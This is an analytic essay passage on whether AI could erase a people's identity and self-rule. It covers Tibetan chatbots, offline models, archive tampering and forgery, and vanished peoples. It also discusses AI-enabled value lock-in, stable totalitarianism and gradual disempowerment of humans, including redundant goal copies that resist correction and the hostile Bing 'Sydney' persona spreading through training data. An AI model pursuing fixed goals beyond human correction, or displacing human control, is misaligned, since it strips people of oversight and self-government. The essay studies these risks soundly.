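Tibetans outside China can already choose between chatbots that give opposite accounts of their history. DeepZang, launched in Lhasa in March 2026, answers in Tibetan that Tibet has been part of China since ancient times. It accuses the Dalai Lama of betraying the motherland, according to translations by the International Campaign for Tibet, an advocacy group. When users ask about Tibetan independence, the national anthem or people who have burned themselves to death in protest, it may tell them to ask something legal. Some users inside China complained about its price and poor translations.

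A monk, Geshe Lobsang Monlam, leads a rival project at the Monlam Tibetan IT Research Center in Dharamshala. Since 2023, its service, Monlam.ai, has offered translation, speech tools and software that turns scanned pages into searchable text. According to the International Campaign for Tibet, which gives no test results, a newer model called Melong handles Tibetan better than Gemini, Claude or DeepSeek. China blocks both services, so the people with the least schooling in Tibetan cannot easily use them.

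Other small languages have gained tools too. In 2023 Meta released speech recognition for more than 1,100 languages, trained largely on recordings of the New Testament, and in 2025 it expanded coverage to more than 1,600. In New Zealand, the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media collected about 300 hours of speech in ten days by asking Māori speakers to read phrases aloud. It used the recordings to build its own speech recognition and kept control of them. Archivists can use such software to transcribe old interviews that nobody has had time to write down.

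A chatbot could also act as a private tutor in a banned language. In the model of parental effort, a tutor that made home teaching easier would raise the culture's long-run share of the population. This assumes that the tutor teaches as well as a parent and that its users do not get caught. The tutor is also a weak substitute for other speakers, because it cannot be a child's playmate or, later, a spouse.

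Some models run without an internet connection, which avoids both the block and the record of questions. A model with four billion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, takes up about two gigabytes when compressed and fits on a cheap memory card. Unlike typed samizdat, it can be copied repeatedly without losing quality. But models this small usually perform worst in the languages with the least training text, and checkpoint software that looks for known files could find a popular model as easily as a recording of the Quran. Changing the file slightly would prevent an exact match, but an officer who opened the app could still discover the model.

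The same tools can also help the police. A recording of a grandmother's stories can help train a child's AI tutor to understand her dialect, but authorities who obtain the recording can use it to train their transcription software too. Te Hiku Media could refuse to hand over its recordings because New Zealand law protected it. A Tibetan group in Lhasa could not count on such protection, so the safest place to build these tools is abroad.

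## Could AI control make the break permanent?

The Monlam centre can build Tibetan software in Dharamshala because China does not govern India. A ruler who wanted to end a people's self-rule for good would have to close refuges like this one, or outlast them. The argument that AI makes this possible has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Every people that regained or founded a state still had members who claimed self-rule.
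2. The claim survived because no ruler controlled every channel through which people passed it on.
3. AI could let a ruler control all of those channels.
4. A ruler with that much control need never lose it.
5. A people that lost its claim under such a ruler would therefore never govern itself again.

Someone who thought each premise 80% likely, independently of the others, could give only a 41% chance to all four being true.

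### Reviving a claim that nobody holds

Estonians and Latvians had no former state to remember when they began to claim self-rule, and writers supplied some of the missing past. Friedrich Reinhold Kreutzwald worked folk tales into an Estonian epic, *Kalevipoeg*, around 1860, and Andrejs Pumpurs published a Latvian one, *Lāčplēsis*, in 1888. A people can therefore invent a claim to self-rule that it did not inherit. But these writers had hundreds of thousands of potential readers who already spoke Estonian or Latvian and knew they were not Germans.

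Written records can sometimes replace living speakers, as in the revival of Hebrew. The Wampanoag of Massachusetts had not spoken their language for more than a century when Jessie Little Doe Baird began to reconstruct it in the 1990s. Her sources included a Bible that English missionaries had printed in 1663 to convert her ancestors. Her daughter grew up speaking the language.

A few enthusiasts have also learned Old Prussian, reconstructed mainly from three sixteenth-century catechisms and some word lists, but they have not become a people with a claim to a state. The Wampanoag still knew that they were Wampanoag after they lost their language. Living peoples have recovered their languages from records, but there is no clear case of a people being restored from records after all its descendants had forgotten that they belonged to it. To make the break permanent, a ruler would have to end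 a people's identity as well as its claim, and identity lasted in every case from Poland to the Jewish diaspora.

### Archives a ruler can alter

Changing a published text used to require the help of the people who owned copies. After the fall of the Soviet police chief Lavrentiy Beria, the publisher of the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia* sent subscribers extra pages on subjects such as the Bering Sea and told them to cut out the article on him. Libraries abroad could ignore the request. In 2009, Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* from customers' e-readers without asking them, because of a copyright problem.

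In 2019 the historian Glenn Tiffert compared printed Chinese law journals from the 1950s with their online editions and found that dozens of articles were missing online. He could make the comparison only because the printed copies still existed. A reader who relied on the online editions would have had no sign that anything was missing.

AI makes it easier to add false records as well as remove true ones. A language model could write thousands of letters, diaries and news reports that agreed with one another, which no human forger has had time to do. Forgery has also helped national movements. Two supposedly medieval Czech manuscripts appeared in 1817 and 1818, and for decades they gave Czechs a heroic early literature. They were probably the work of the librarian Václav Hanka and his friends. Tomáš Masaryk, later the first president of Czechoslovakia, helped expose them as forgeries in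 1886. By then the Czech movement had newspapers, schools and a theatre, and it carried on without the manuscripts.

Mass forgery might do the most damage by discrediting genuine records. If anyone can forge a convincing letter from a prison camp, a prisoner's granddaughter who owns a real one will find it harder to persuade others that it is genuine.

Archivists can detect changes to a digital file with a cryptographic hash, a short number that a computer calculates from the file. Changing even one letter changes the number. If an archive publishes the number, anyone can later recalculate it to check whether the file has changed. From 1995 an American company, Surety, printed such numbers in the *New York Times*, so a forger would have had to alter newspapers in libraries around the world. But a hash cannot show that a document was true to begin with, and it protects only files that somebody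 registered before the ruler changed them.

### Peoples who vanished without AI

The Polabian Slavs, who lived between the Elbe and the Oder, threw off German rule in 983, and many of them stayed independent until the twelfth century. Niklot, a prince of the Obotrites, died fighting the Saxons in 1160. His son Pribislav accepted Christianity and got most of the land back as a vassal. His descendants ruled Mecklenburg until 1918, but they and their subjects had long since become German. The language lasted longest in a poor district west of the Elbe. Around 1725 an innkeeper there, Johann Parum Schultze, wrote that once he and three others in his village were dead, nobody would know the Slavic word for dog.

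The Teutonic Knights rewarded Old Prussian nobles who converted and stayed loyal, and these families came to speak German. The peasants kept their language for centuries, but their pastors often preached through interpreters. The first book in Prussian, a catechism, appeared in 1545, about three centuries after the conquest began. A plague in 1709–11 killed perhaps a third of East Prussia's population, probably including some of the last speakers.

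None of these rulers controlled every channel, since they had few village schools and could not monitor what people said in farmhouses. The two peoples disappeared anyway, because settlers surrounded them, their leading families joined the conquerors, and they had almost no clergy or books of their own. Most surviving peoples have not won a state, as the world has about 7,000 languages and the United Nations has 193 members.

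So gaps in a ruler's control were not enough to preserve a people's identity. They may still have been necessary, but the four successful cases cannot prove it, because all four peoples lived under rulers whose control had gaps. The secret Jews of Portugal, who could practise only at home, came closest to living without such gaps, and most, but not all, of their families assimilated. This supports the premise that gaps are necessary, but it is only one case.

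The vanished peoples also show that a ruler can end a people without AI, and a small people today should not assume it will be as lucky as the Poles or Lithuanians.

### Control with gaps

No government can yet listen to every conversation at home, so AI does not control all the channels through which a people passes on its identity. But a ruler who keeps most children from learning that identity does not need to reach the rest, because fewer people pass it on in each generation. Suppose that each generation passes the identity to only 30% of its children, that nobody outside the home helps, and that the population stays the same size. Of seven million people, about 57,000 would still have that identity after four generations, roughly a century.

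The 30% is invented, and nobody has measured how AI would affect it. Parents might also respond by teaching harder, as the model of cultural substitution predicts. But they would have to keep this up in every generation, with fewer families to help each time.

### How a regime might last indefinitely

Ord uses the term "unrecoverable dystopia" for a civilisation that survives in a terrible form with no way out. He distinguishes dystopias that nobody wants, those that some people enforce on the rest, and those that most of their inhabitants want. A conquered people would normally face an enforced dystopia. If their grandchildren came to prefer the conqueror's language and history, they would be closer to living in a desired one.

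In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill uses "value lock-in" to mean an event after which one set of values persists for an extremely long time. Well-meaning people, not only tyrants, could lock in a moral mistake, as a society that accepted slavery might once have done.

Past dictatorships did not last very long. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an article by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, attributes their end to some combination of foreign rivals, resistance at home and failed successions. AI might help a ruler with all three. It could give him better weapons than his foreign rivals have, find opponents before they organise, and go on carrying out his wishes after his death.

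Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly any mental task as well as a person. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that an institution run by such systems could keep the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Human institutions drift because each new generation of officials understands the founders a little differently, whereas software can be copied exactly and the copies can check one another.

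Suppose an institution keeps three copies of its goals, and each copy has a one-in-1,000 chance of being corrupted in a given year. Every year it compares the copies and replaces any that disagrees with the other two. The chance that two are corrupted in the same year is about three in a million, so this should happen about once in 330,000 years. With five copies, three would have to be corrupted in the same year, which should happen about once in 100 million years.

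An instruction can be stored exactly and still be unclear in a new situation. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could consult a stored AI, or even a simulation of a founder's brain, and restart it from the original copy whenever its judgement seemed to drift. Their argument assumes that people can build AI that reliably pursues the goals they give it, and that the institution has enough power to stop anyone from interfering.

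### Doubts about permanence

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller doubts that any reproducing species could stay in one social condition for tens of thousands of generations. People would keep evolving, and some would inherit traits that helped them evade control. They could easily exploit an AI with fixed goals, and an AI flexible enough to keep up with them would probably change its goals too.

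Miller's argument is stronger against a strictly permanent tyranny than against a very long one. Ten thousand human generations take about 250,000 years, whereas software can change in an afternoon. A system might also change its methods while keeping its goal, as Finnveden and colleagues envisage. But Miller is right that nobody has shown that a system could do this over such a long period.

Rulers also change their aims much sooner than that. China's Communist Party has reversed its policy on minority languages since the 1980s, and a future leader could reverse it again without the party losing power. If officials built the current policy into an AI system that their successors could not alter, they would constrain the party as well as the Tibetans, and most politicians would hesitate to do that.

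AI systems can also fail in ways that extra copies do not prevent, because comparing copies cannot reveal a flaw they all share. Surveillance data can mislead a model because frightened people hide what they think. A model trained on Ukrainian votes from 1950 would not have predicted the protests of 1990 in the districts hit hardest by the famine. A ruler could reduce such errors by recording private conversations, but people would adapt to that too.

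Rival states are probably the strongest obstacle to a worldwide regime. No empire has come close to ruling everyone. The British Empire at its peak ruled about a quarter of the world's people and land, and communist governments ruled about a third of the world's people in the mid-1980s, though not as one state. The organization 80,000 Hours estimates the chance of stable totalitarianism at below 1%, partly because it gives a ruler who had the technology and tried to entrench himself only a 5% chance of success. The economist Bryan Caplan gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. Both forecasts are guesses, and they are about different outcomes.

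### Outlasting a people

A regime only has to outlast a people's identity to make the loss permanent. Suppose it has a 1% chance each year of collapsing or abandoning its policy and that, as before, 30% of children in each 25-year generation keep their identity.

| Years under the regime | Chance that the regime and policy last this long | People who still have the identity, out of 7 million |
|---|---|---|
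| 50 | 61% | 630,000 |
| 100 | 37% | 57,000 |
| 200 | 13% | 460 |
| 300 | 5% | 4 |

This regime would almost certainly fall within a thousand years, but it would have a better than one-in-three chance of first reducing the people to less than 1% of its original number. Tibetans or Uyghurs can therefore learn little about their own prospects from estimates of the risk of a permanent world regime. In the Baltic states, far more than 30% of children kept their identity under Soviet rule.

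### One people or all of humanity

A people under one state usually has resources that humanity as a whole would lack.

| | One people under a state that uses AI | Humanity under one regime that uses AI | Humanity with no conqueror, as AI takes over culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members out of reach | Emigrants and their descendants | None | None |
| Records out of reach | Libraries and servers abroad | Only what people manage to hide | Many, if anyone still consults them |
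| Rival powers | Other states | None | Other states and companies, which also rely on AI |
| Living memory of another life | Possible abroad for as long as exile communities last | Ends with the first generations | Ends with the first generations |

Exile communities can keep a claim alive, but they also assimilate, and a government can pressure their relatives. If the identity survived only in exile, these communities might still restore the language and the memory, as rabbis from other cities taught Amsterdam's former converts. Restoring self-rule would be much harder in a homeland where everyone now had another identity. A people that came back after a complete break could face a conflict like the one between Zionists and Palestinian Arabs.

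The case that AI control could make the break permanent is strongest for a single world regime, because it would have no outside enemy and no library would be beyond its control. But such a regime is also the hardest to establish. Cultural differences between countries would give no protection once one regime governed them all.

### Losing influence without a conqueror

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control over culture without anyone planning it. They treat ideas, customs and stories as variants that compete for people's attention. Until now, a variant could spread only through people, so one that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. The Shakers, an American sect that forbade its members to have children, shrank from several thousand to two or three. This limit ruled out the most harmful ideas, though many other harmful ones lasted for centuries.

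AI can write stories, choose what people see and keep them company. If AI did most of this work, an idea could spread because AI systems passed it on easily, whether or not it was good for anyone. It could also spread faster than people learned to resist it. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody and sometimes hostile character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and models from other companies could later imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

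The milder outcome in their account resembles the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Indigenous artists have better tools and larger audiences than before, but their cultures have little influence in the states around them. Humans could likewise produce more art than ever while AI systems shaped most of what people read, watched and believed. In the worse outcome, people would no longer understand the culture around them or benefit from it.

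A conquered people can blame its conqueror for the loss of its culture, but cultural change caused by AI may have no obvious culprit. Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, argues that people notice when they cannot find work or when their votes stop counting, but may not notice a change in culture, because culture shapes what they want. He proposes that governments track the human share of popular works, of decisions about what audiences see, and of everyday conversation, and that a sharp fall should trigger a review. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) describes AI's influence as partly invisible, whereas people can usually tell when another person is influencing them. It adds that a few companies and states control the most advanced models, so someone may benefit from the cultural change even if nobody planned it.

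The Irish experience partly contradicts Sahoo. Parents willingly gave up Irish, but within two generations the Gaelic League was mourning its loss. People can come to miss something they once wanted to be rid of. This was possible in Ireland because hundreds of thousands still spoke the language, so the others could see what they had lost. If all of humanity gradually changed in the same way, people could compare themselves only with the past.

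Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that slides towards disaster with hardly any opposition. Their feedback loops all make matters worse, but real societies also resist. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811–12, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI differently, which makes a uniform worldwide loss less likely. He concedes that machine-breaking often had only short-lived direct effects. People also rebel more readily over a lost job than over a chatbot they enjoy talking to, and Jedlička expects some people to grow attached to AI and defend it.

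*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad. It argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, that AI reliably doing what they wanted might give them more control over events, and that society could deal with problems as they appeared. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that obedient AI is not enough, because companies and states that kept people in charge could lose to competitors that did not. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, expects an intermediate stage in which people compete with teams of humans and AI. Those teams could win if they worked faster, even if their results were further from human values.

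Much depends on whether people who chose to hand control to AI could later take it back. If they never could, their descendants would be a subjugated people, however well the AI governed.
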